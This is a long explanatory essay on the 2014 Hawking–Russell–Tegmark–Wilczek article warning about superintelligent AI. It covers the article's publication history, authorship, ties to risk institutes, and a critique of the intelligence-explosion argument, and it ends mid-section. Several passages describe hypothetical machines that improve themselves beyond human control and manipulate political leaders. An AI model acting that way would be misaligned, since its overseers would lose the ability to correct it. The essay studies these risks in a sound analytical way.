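# The 2014 article on superintelligent machines by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

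## The article, its authors and the film behind it

In the spring of 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short opinion article on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that machines smarter than humans are possible, that building them could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that little serious research was being done on the matter outside a few non-profit institutes.

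The article came out twice within about two weeks. The American news site the Huffington Post published it first, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), around the weekend of 18–20 April, when the science fiction film *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas. The British newspaper The Independent ran the second version, Hawking, Russell and colleagues' *Stephen Hawking* (2014), on 1 May. That short title is the start of a long headline, in which Hawking's name is followed by a quoted remark about the film ending "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The quoted remark does not appear in the article. The other three authors appear only in the byline and in a reference to "a group of leading scientists" under the headline. A blogger who reposted the Huffington Post text later in May titled it *Beware of Super Machines* (2014) and credited it to "Steven Hawking".

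The two texts differ little. The opening words changed because the film was already playing by May. Our worst mistake "ever" became our worst mistake "in history", and the Huffington Post's "small non-profit institutes" became "non-profit institutes". The Independent version also omits "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" from the last sentence, which is addressed to everyone.

### The argument, paragraph by paragraph

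The Huffington Post version has six paragraphs and a little over 500 words. It begins with the film. The authors write that a Hollywood story about a thinking machine makes it easy to dismiss the idea as science fiction, and that this could be the worst mistake people ever make.

In the second paragraph, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek write that AI research is moving fast. They cite self-driving cars, a computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana as recent products of that research. They call these products symptoms of an "IT arms race" driven by record investment and supported by a maturing body of theory, and they expect far greater advances in the coming decades.

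Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek then turn to the benefits. They argue that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might do once AI tools magnify it. Ending war, disease and poverty is high on their list of hopes. The paragraph ends with the line that later readers quoted most readily, that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history".

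The fourth paragraph opens with a warning that the same event could be humanity's last unless people find ways around the dangers. Two of the risks are fairly near. Armed forces were considering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, and the authors note that the United Nations and the campaign group Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty against them. Later, AI might bring both great wealth and great upheaval to the economy, a point taken from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

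The fifth paragraph goes beyond both. The authors write that no law of physics stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than those in a human brain. They add the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, and use the writer Vernor Vinge's word "singularity" for this. Such machines might outwit financial markets, out-invent scientists, manipulate political leaders and build weapons that people cannot understand. They write that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

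In the last paragraph, the authors say that experts are not hard at work on securing a good outcome, despite the stakes. They imagine a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly tell the aliens to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on, yet the authors think people were treating AI in more or less that way. They say that serious research is lacking, give four institutes as examples of exceptions, and close by telling readers to ask themselves what they can do now to improve the odds.

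That ending is vaguer than people who publicised the article made it sound. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, described it as a call for more research. MIT News summarised it as a plea to spend more money on investigating benefits and risks. The call for more research is a fair inference from the article's complaint that little was being done. But the article mentions money only once, when it describes the investment that was already speeding up AI.

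### The film

*Transcendence* was the first film that Wally Pfister directed, after a long career as a cinematographer. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher. Anti-technology terrorists shoot him with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn, a fellow researcher, uploads his mind to a computer and then connects it to the internet, where it quickly gathers money, knowledge and power. Over the next two years, the uploaded Caster builds a laboratory in a desert town and invents treatments that heal the sick. He also becomes able to enter and control the minds of the people he has treated. His old colleagues, including a mentor played by Morgan Freeman, become frightened and work with the government and the terrorists to destroy him with a computer virus. The virus also disables most of the world's electronics.

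The title and the runaway growth were the parts of the film that mattered to the article. Caster uses "transcendence" for what The Independent's *Transcendence, film review* explained as the singularity, the moment when a computer network exceeds human intelligence. The runaway growth is the part of the story closest to Good's idea. The article did not depend on the upload, and it acknowledged that a real transition might "play out differently" from the one on screen.

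On 9 May, Russell discussed the film on American radio with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). According to The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), which drew on the broadcast, Russell found the uploading of a human mind "the most difficult part to swallow". The film's scientists do it with about twenty-five electrodes, while a brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections. Koch pointed out that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Both men still thought the larger worry about intelligent machines was sound. Russell said that a machine able to improve its own software and hardware would soon go far beyond human comprehension. Such a machine would not need to contain an uploaded mind.

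The film proved a poor commercial choice for carrying a serious message, though nobody could have known that when the article was being prepared. Warner Bros. released it in the United States on 18 April, and it reached British cinemas a week later. It took $23.0 million in the United States, according to Rotten Tomatoes, and about $103 million worldwide, against a budget of between $100 million and $150 million. Fewer than one in five of the reviews the site collected were favourable. In *Transcendence*, a review for the British film magazine *Sight & Sound*, Atkinson (2014) complained of "vast plot holes" and of actors staring at screens, but he credited the film with raising "large, troublesome ideas" that it was too timid to pursue. He also predicted that everyone would forget it within a few years. The Independent's own reviewer was kinder, calling it "stylish and entertaining", though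 not very plausible.

### Artificial intelligence as a newspaper reader knew it

The article's second paragraph mentions products that its readers had seen on television or carried in a pocket. Google had been testing self-driving cars on Californian roads for several years, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. The *Jeopardy!* winner was Watson, IBM's system for answering quiz clues in ordinary English. It searched a large store of text for candidate answers, estimated each one's chance of being right, and pressed the buzzer only when the highest estimate was high enough. In February 2011 it beat two of the quiz's most successful human champions. Apple put Siri, which answers spoken requests, into the iPhone later that year. Google Now followed in 2012 and was designed to show users what they needed before they asked, such as the traffic on the way to work. Microsoft had unveiled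 its assistant, Cortana, only weeks before the article, at the beginning of April 2014.

The article used these systems to show how much effort and money was flowing into the field. It did not use them as evidence that machines would one day match people across the board. They would have been weak evidence for that, because each did only one kind of job. Watson, for example, could not drive. Russell had made the economic point at more length in February, when he spoke to researchers from the American charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell's published notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he observed that a marginal improvement in an AI algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to one company, and he expected the market pressure to grow.

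The article does not mention deep learning, which was then changing the field. In deep learning, engineers train many-layered networks of simple computing units on very large sets of examples. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used it to win a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that specialised in it.

The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Newsletter* (2015) described a year in which the science advanced steadily, without a grand theoretical breakthrough, but public awareness of AI changed. In its account, speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition had arrived in consumer products, Google and Facebook were buying AI and robotics companies, and people suddenly noticed that AI had left the laboratory. The 2014 article appeared during this change.

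### Two terms and four institutes

A superintelligence is a machine whose general intelligence is far beyond the human level. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic and a good chess program beats the world champion, but neither is a superintelligence, because neither can do anything else. The Georgia newsletter defined the term more strictly in a survey of a little over 70 people connected with its institute, as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Respondents saw a real gap between such a machine and one that merely equals a person. Only 7% thought that human-level AI would never come, while 27% said so of superintelligence. The poll was informal, and the newsletter warned against reading much into it.

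An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed half the world's population would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. In the article, "superintelligent" occurs only in the Huffington Post headline, and "existential risk" only in the name of an institute. The authors preferred plainer language and described an existential risk as "the last" event in human history.

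The four institutes they named were all non-profits concerned with such risks. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 to examine technologies that might threaten human survival. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, concentrated on how to make highly capable AI safe. Tegmark, Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute only in March 2014. It officially launched on 24 May (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*), after both versions of the article had appeared.

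### The four authors

Hawking, then 72, was probably the most famous living scientist. His reputation among physicists came from his work on black holes, above all his finding that they should slowly give off radiation, and from his attempts to join gravity with quantum theory. The public knew him for his 1988 best-seller, *A Brief History of Time*, and for his synthetic voice. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, had paralysed him over several decades. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that by the end of 2014 he was speaking through a new system that involved a basic form of AI.

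Russell was the only AI researcher of the four. He taught computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Carnegie Council (2020) called the book "hugely influential" and dated its first edition to 1995. In *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence*, MIRI, a Berkeley institute named in the article, described it as the most widely used AI textbook in the world. Russell's interest in the risks predated the film. The textbook has a discussion headed "What if we succeed?", and in the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI, which left him thinking that most of his colleagues did not want to discuss them. He told GiveWell in February 2014 that he expected enormous benefits from advanced AI, but that careless deployment would forfeit all of them.

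Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, had just published *Our Mathematical Universe*, a popular book arguing that physical reality is a mathematical structure. Wilczek, also at MIT, had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for explaining how the strong force, which holds the atomic nucleus together, grows weaker as particles get closer.

This division of expertise has some bearing on how far a reader can trust the article. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek, all eminent physicists, could speak with authority on whether any physical law prevents a machine from out-computing a brain. Only Russell had professional standing on the pace of AI research or on whether people could control such a machine, yet The Independent's headline named Hawking alone.

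The four men also had closer ties to the institutes they praised than readers could tell. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, as Moss noted in her announcement. Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Wilczek was listed as a member of that institute's board in a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute before the May launch. By early 2015 Hawking and Russell were also advising the Future of Life Institute. The short biographies beneath the article list the men's university posts, prizes and books, but neither version mentions any of these connections.

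## How the authors came together and how the text was written

The article originated at the Future of Life Institute, the youngest of the four institutes it praised. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book on the future of AI, gives the fullest account of how the article came about. The account is one participant's recollection, written about three years later, and Tegmark had good reason to be proud of the article. Other evidence fits poorly with parts of it.

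### A new institute

Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014 was not to complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. His oldest complaint was that technology was gaining power faster than people were gaining the wisdom to manage it. He had worried about this since he learned of the nuclear arms race at fourteen, and he had included a chapter on it in *Our Mathematical Universe*. While he toured with that book in January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, talked about starting a non-profit. She insisted on a hopeful name. Bostrom's group at Oxford was already called the Future of Humanity Institute, so they chose "Future of Life Institute".

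They found the other founders within a few weeks. On 22 January, over dinner in Santa Cruz, California, they persuaded the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who already ran another non-profit with Tegmark, to join. The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, just after Google had bought it. Seeing how much the company had grown gave him what he calls a "visceral feeling" that it might succeed in building general intelligence. The next evening he described the planned institute to Jaan Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to fund it with up to $100,000 a year. The day after that, Tegmark walked through the London Science Museum and left in tears, wondering whether people were making themselves obsolete. The last founder, a Harvard graduate student named Viktoriya Krakovna, came to dinner at the Tegmarks' house five days later. Tegmark writes that the institute "had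 been born" during the meal.

By that reckoning the institute dates from early February 2014, earlier than either of the dates usually given. The March date fits its first meeting, on the 15th. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts both the founding and the launch in May, when the founders celebrated the institute's incorporation on the 23rd and held a public event at MIT the next evening. The dates do not really conflict, because a group of friends agreed on the idea in February, began work in March and had a legal organisation by late May. The article came out between the start of that work and the incorporation.

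### From the first meeting to the front page

About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to the Tegmarks' house on 15 March. They thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but broadly agreed that the institute's first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. This research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human direction. Tegmark thought most AI researchers either ignored the long-term risks or saw any mention of them as scaremongering. Many of the worried researchers he knew hesitated to speak up in case colleagues thought them alarmist.

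Wilczek, who taught physics at MIT alongside Tegmark, proposed starting with an opinion article that would make the subject harder to ignore. The article addressed newspaper readers, but from the beginning the group most wanted to change the behaviour of AI researchers, and public attention was a way of reaching them.

Tegmark approached Hawking, whom he knew through physics, and Russell, whom he had never met, and both agreed to sign. Tegmark does not explain the choice, but he probably wanted Hawking to draw attention to the piece and Russell to add expertise in AI, since the other three signatories were physicists. Russell was already connected to the cause. GiveWell's notes of 28 February, two weeks before the meeting in Tegmark's house, list him as an adviser to the Cambridge centre.

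Tegmark and Russell first met in person in June, in a Paris café, well over a month after both versions of the article had appeared. Russell explained that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level machines were a real possibility this century, and that some of the questions about keeping them beneficial were so hard that research had to start now. They had already made roughly the same case in the article. They must have agreed on its wording remotely, and Tegmark's only description of the process is "many edits."

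The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned the article down, even though Hawking was the world's best-known physicist and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize. Tegmark gives no reasons for the rejections. The article was published about five weeks after it was first suggested. The sentence that lists Cortana among recent landmarks was probably written no earlier than the beginning of April, when Microsoft unveiled it. In the opening, the film "debuts this weekend", which fits only the days around 18 April.

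The version the newspapers saw may therefore have differed from the published one. Tegmark does not mention *Transcendence* when he describes how the article came about. The reference to the film may have been in the first draft, or the authors may have added it late to give editors a reason to run the article that week.

After the rejections, Tegmark posted the article through his blog account at the Huffington Post, which let invited contributors publish without pay. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder and editor, emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at number one. She placed it at the top of the front page, and Tegmark credits that placement with a wave of coverage that lasted the rest of the year. However, when the technology site HackerNoon later linked to the original page, the web address had Hawking's name in it, not Tegmark's. Huffington Post staff may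 have moved the article when they promoted it, or Tegmark may have been simplifying.

Readers were sharing *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* by 22 April. A blogger quoted its opening that day and remarked that it was unusual to see Hawking co-author an opinion piece, especially one tied to a blockbuster.

### Russell's recollection

Russell has told the story differently. Martin Ford, who writes about technology and employment, asked him about the article for *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews. In the resulting chapter, *Stuart J. Russell*, Russell begins with a call from National Public Radio, which wanted to interview him about *Transcendence*. He was living in Paris, where the film had not opened, so he saw it in Boston during a stopover on his way back from a conference in Iceland. He was amused to see Berkeley's computer science department on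 the screen, but when a terrorist shot the AI professor, he found himself shrinking into his seat.

Russell told Ford that the article was "at least superficially, a review of the movie", but that its real message was that people could cede control of their future to machines. He did not mention the meeting at Tegmark's house, Wilczek's suggestion or the newspapers that rejected the article.

The events cannot have happened in that order. The programme of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics in Reykjavik, lists a talk by Russell and colleagues on Wednesday 23 April. If this was his Icelandic conference, he reached the Boston cinema after the Huffington Post version was out. Even if it was not, he could hardly have bought a ticket before the film opened on 18 April, and by then the article had gone round the newspapers. The visit was much more likely preparation for the Science Friday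 radio discussion broadcast on 9 May.

There may be an innocent explanation. Ford asked about the Independent version, which appeared on 1 May, after the Iceland conference. Four years later, Russell could easily have mixed up the film, the radio call and the British publication. His account still shows, as Tegmark's does not, that at least one author saw the film as a vehicle for the article and the review as a pretext.

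Tegmark is therefore the better guide to the sequence of events. Hawking died in 2018, and neither he nor Wilczek is known to have described how the article was written, so Tegmark is the only source for the claim that the idea was Wilczek's. The claim is believable partly because Tegmark had nothing to gain by crediting someone else.

### The older text underneath

For its annual question at the beginning of 2013, the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what people should be worried about. Tegmark answered in *Life As We Know It* that they should worry about not being worried. He took up the theme again in January 2014 in "Humanity in Jeopardy", an essay for the Huffington Post. Parts of the article he wrote with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek share so much wording with his 2013 answer that they are plainly a revision of it.

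| Subject | Edge, 2013 | HuffPost, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is possible | "no physical law precluding particles from being arranged" to compute better | "no physical law precluding particles from being organized" to compute better |
| Self-improvement | Superhuman machines "could rapidly design even better machines" | Superhuman machines "could repeatedly improve their design even further" |
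| Superiority over people | "out-inventing and out-patenting all human researchers" | "out-inventing human researchers" |
| What is at stake | The "best or worst thing ever to happen to life as we know it" | "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" |
| When | Some experts doubtful, Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2030 | No date |
| What to do | Spend at least 1% of GDP on the question | Readers should ask themselves what they can do |

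Smaller details also carried over from the earlier text. Both texts use *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars as signs of progress, and both say Good "realized" his idea in 1965. Tegmark complained in 2013 that people were "curiously complacent", and the Huffington Post headline is about transcending complacency.

Most of the changes made the argument more cautious. In 2013 Tegmark thought it "quite clear" that the effects of superhuman machines would be explosive if such machines ever came. The four authors wrote only that an explosive transition "is possible". Tegmark had described machines that would outsmart all financial markets, out-invent all researchers and out-manipulate all leaders. The four removed each "all" and the mention of patents, and added weapons that people cannot understand. They also sharpened Tegmark's loose statement that "whoever or whatever controls this technology"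 would soon be the richest and most powerful party on Earth. They wrote instead that it matters in the short term who controls AI, but that in the long term perhaps nobody can.

The article left out Tegmark's earlier proposal to spend 1% of GDP. He had argued that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to devote at least 1% of GDP to studying it and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that meant roughly $170 billion a year. Matching the two percentages is only a rule of thumb, because how much a society should spend on a danger also depends on how far the money would reduce it. By Tegmark's own later description, the field consisted of a handful of independent thinkers, who could not have absorbed a thousandth of that sum. Had the article included the figure, readers would probably have focused on it. The four writers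 put nothing in its place, which is why their text ends with a question to the reader rather than a request.

The article leaves out much of what Tegmark wrote in his 2013 answer. He had written that intelligent machines would probably be conscious, that they might not fear death because they could restore themselves from backups, and that a group of them might feel like one organism. He had also asked whether people would regard them as descendants or as conquerors. He later argued in *Life 3.0* that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk, since a driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The hopes in the article are also more modest. Tegmark had written in 2013 of overcoming mortality and filling much of the observable universe with life, while the article speaks of ending war, disease and poverty.

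### Other hands

The article also includes passages on autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, the message from the aliens and the list of institutes, none of which appear in the 2013 answer. Some of this material probably came from Russell. In the February conversation that GiveWell summarised, he discussed autonomous weapons at some length and named the United Nations and Human Rights Watch among the supporters of a ban, both of which the article also names. He warned that a drone could easily be modified to "acquire and eliminate human targets", and the article describes weapons that "choose and eliminate their own targets". When he observed that there was little research on AI risks, he also mentioned the Cambridge centre. GiveWell compiled the notes, so the exact words may not be Russell's, but the ideas come in an order close to the article's.

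Wilczek is another possible source for the passage on weapons. At the institute's launch in May, he spoke on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, McAfee on the economic themes of *The Second Machine Age*, and Tallinn on long-term AI and the singularity. The article divides the dangers the same way, into weapons soon, the economy later and superhuman machines after that. When Tegmark announced the event, he promised a discussion of how to improve the chances of "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks", which are the article's closing words. The article was by then a month old, so he may have taken the phrase from it.

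The most quoted passages seem to go back to Russell. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of AI, he describes a 2013 talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and he compared the uproar this would cause with the mild response to the prospect of superintelligence. He also told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. If he remembers correctly, he had used both the alien message and the article's best-known line months before Tegmark contacted him.

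In May 2014, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who could not have known about the talk, guessed that Tegmark had initiated and written the article. He wrote that The Independent's presentation made Hawking look like the leading figure, but that an earlier text by Tegmark was very similar in content and style.

*Life 3.0* later confirmed most of the guess about who took the initiative, though it was Wilczek who had proposed the article. It is less certain who drafted the text. The shared sentences show that whoever drafted the middle of the article had Tegmark's earlier words to hand, and Tegmark himself is by far the most likely person. He also reused the list of "out-" verbs in *Life 3.0*, almost word for word and without crediting anyone, which suggests that the list was his own. But comparing the texts cannot show who made the many edits, who took out the 1% or who decided to call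 an explosion merely possible. Any of the four could have insisted on those changes, which matter as much to the article's meaning as the phrases that were kept.

No sentence in the article has a known source in Hawking's earlier writing, and the passages that can be traced lead back to Tegmark or Russell. A reader should therefore be wary of attributing any particular line to Hawking. His signature still means that he vouched for the article, since people who sign a joint statement do so whether or not they drafted it.

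### The text that reached The Independent

It is not known how the article got from the Huffington Post to The Independent. Tegmark's account goes directly from Arianna Huffington's email to the coverage that followed, without mentioning The Independent. Russell did not explain it to Ford either, although Ford's question was about the Independent version. Hawking lived in Cambridge and Russell is British, so either could have offered the article to a London editor. An editor there could just as well have seen it online and asked to run it.

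Besides the changes to the opening and the ending, The Independent's version has several careful edits, none of which affects the argument. The aliens' "text message" became a "message", and the weapons that chose "their own targets" now chose "targets". The Huffington Post version had called the Cambridge institute the "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk", a surprising mistake in an article signed by three of its advisers. The Independent printed the proper name. It also corrected Hawking's biography, placing him in Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics.

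The cut in the last sentence has slightly more effect. The missing phrase, about "scientists, industrialists and generals", named the people in a position to act, who did the research, paid for it or might use it in war. The Independent's readers saw only "All of us", with no indication of who was chiefly responsible. An editor may have made the cut only to save a few words.

The Independent lists the authors alphabetically, as Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, and so do the biographies under the Huffington Post version, so the order doesn't show how much each contributed. Others who shared the article changed the order. *We should take Skynet seriously*, a blog post of 22 April, puts Tegmark second and Russell third. The Cambridge centre CSER put Tegmark first in its notice, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, which misquotes the article's title and describes him,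 Russell and Hawking as "CSER advisors".

Hawking thus came first only because the names were in alphabetical order, but the headline in London's Independent quoted him alone. Readers would naturally assume that he had said or written the quoted remark. Beneath the headline, the newspaper ran a photograph of him with a caption in which he alone suggests taking AI more seriously. The remark is not in the article, though it reflects the article's general point well enough. Newspaper staff usually write headlines, but Hawking may have supplied the remark separately.

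The biographies were the natural place to disclose the authors' ties to two of the institutes they recommended. The link to the Cambridge centre seems fairly harmless, and the centre advertised it. The link to the Future of Life Institute is more awkward, because Wilczek came up with the article at the institute's first meeting and Tegmark counts it as the institute's first project. The authors didn't ask readers for money, and nothing suggests that they hoped to profit. But they told the public that serious research was being done at the institute, which had so far produced little beyond the article and some meetings at a co-author's house.

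## The claim that machines could surpass the brain and improve themselves

Two sentences in the middle of the article carry its boldest claim. The argument in them has five steps, some of which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek leave unstated:

1. A human brain is an arrangement of particles that computes.
2. No physical law prevents some other arrangement from computing better.
3. Machines more intelligent than people are therefore possible.
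4. Such machines could improve their own design, and keep doing so.
5. An "explosive transition" is therefore possible.

Physicists can defend steps 1 to 3 using what they know about matter, but steps 4 and 5 depend on how hard it is to speed up research, which no law of physics determines.

### From particles to superhuman machines

Few scientists would dispute step 1, but it has two well-known opponents. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding relies on brain processes that no computer can reproduce. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a computer running a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called these arguments "widely respected" and accepted that the singularity might never come if either man was right.

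Neither Searle's argument nor Penrose's weakens the article's claim much. A machine that out-invented human researchers would matter just as much even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers cannot match the brain, but engineers might still build another device that uses the same physical processes as the brain. The article's claim is about arrangements of particles, which include more than silicon chips.

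Step 2 is the strongest. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from living cells. Computer designers face none of these limits, so it would be a strange coincidence if the brain were the best computer that matter can form. The authors overreach only when they introduce the point by saying that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", since signals cannot travel faster than light and erasing information always uses a little energy. These limits are probably far above anything a brain does, so step 2 still holds, but they mean that no machine could go on improving for ever.

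Step 3 also requires the right kind of computation, which the article does not mention. More computation does not by itself make a machine more intelligent. Vinge illustrated this by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that thinks in better ways. The argument from physics shows that both can exist, but not how to organise the particles to produce either.

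The absence of a physical law against superhuman machines does not show when they will be built, since no law of physics stopped the Romans from building an aeroplane. The article gives no probability that such machines will come and no date, leaving out the forecast in Tegmark's answer for Edge. But a reader who accepts the physical argument can no longer dismiss the machines as mere science fiction, which the authors call a mistake in their opening lines.

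### What Good and Vinge argued

The authors rely for step 4 on I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

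Good's argument is elegant but not a proof, although a Gizmodo piece about him calls it a "simple and elegant proof". Good compared the machine with one clever person, but thousands of people design a modern computer together, using laboratories and factories to test their ideas. A machine could outperform each of them and still fall short of the whole group. Even if it outperformed the group, Good's argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build.

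Good thought that building the machine required a deeper understanding of the human brain or human thought, and most of his paper is about a theory of how groups of nerve cells store memories and meanings. Unlike Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who borrowed his idea, he wanted people to hurry. He began by saying that the survival of man depended on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

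Good called the machine the last invention that people would have to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out this condition. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends the sentence just before it. The article's line that creating AI might be the "last" event in human history seems to echo Good, but he meant that machines would do the inventing afterwards, whereas the article means that there might be no people left.

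Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong. Vinge quoted it in 1993 and made his own, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion. He thought it could come from a superhuman computer, from large networks that "wake up", from people who become superhuman through close links with computers, or from biologists improving the brain itself. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI. By any route, progress would then speed up until "our models must be discarded", and he used "singularity" to mean this failure of prediction. The article uses the word only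 for the self-improvement of machines.

Vinge was also more willing than Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek to describe how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than most people assumed. In that case the brain might have had ten billion times the computing power of the machines of 1993, and hardware might stop improving before it caught up. People would then have very powerful computers that never became intelligent. Vinge thought this would look like both a golden age and an end of progress.

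### The 2008–09 panel

A panel of AI researchers had considered the intelligence explosion a few years before the article, and most of them did not expect one. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel in 2008 to discuss the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by email and telephone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

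*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Its members were better placed than the 2014 article's three physicists to judge the prospects of AI research, so their view deserves some weight.

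That weight is limited, however, because the interim report gives no probability and no argument for why self-improvement would stall. The panellists were also judging at a time when, as Horvitz and Selman admitted, AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing". In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, but that five years on, at about the time the article came out, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

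Some panellists had asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence, and simple arithmetic supports their request.

### Why the length of each step matters

Suppose that a machine's first improvement to its own design takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes 6 months and the third takes 3. However many improvements there are, they all fit within 24 months. If each improvement instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easiest ones are made first, ten improvements take about 191 months, or nearly 16 years, and the eleventh takes about two and a half more years.

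| Time for each improvement, compared with the one before | Time for the first ten | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | Just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% shorter | 78 months | 120 months |
| The same | 120 months | No limit |
| 10% longer | 191 months | No limit |

In every row the machine can "repeatedly improve" its design, as the article says it could. Something like an explosion follows only in the top two rows, and in one of those it takes a decade. The outcome depends on the ratio between one step and the next, which the article does not discuss. The article calls an explosion only "possible", which is defensible without knowing the ratio but is compatible with many different outcomes. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong.

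Economists have since made the same point more precisely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient and nothing else changes. They call this percentage an elasticity. If it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up by itself. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. If each improvement in the toy example doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, each step takes 2^(1 − *e*) times as long as the one before, where *e* is the elasticity. Steps that halve in length need an elasticity of 2, and steps that lengthen by 10% correspond to about 0.86.

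For AI, the elasticity is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is that better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure the indirect effect by multiplying the strengths of its two links. In a hypothetical case where the direct effect is 0.4 and the links are 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.96, and progress slowly fades. If the first link were 0.9 instead, the total would be 1.03 and progress could accelerate. A small error in measuring either link could therefore reverse the forecast.

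### What could slow the machines down

The dispute over these quantities is older than the article. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to rewrite itself might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that no single machine was likely to do so, because progress came from many small innovations spread across the whole economy.

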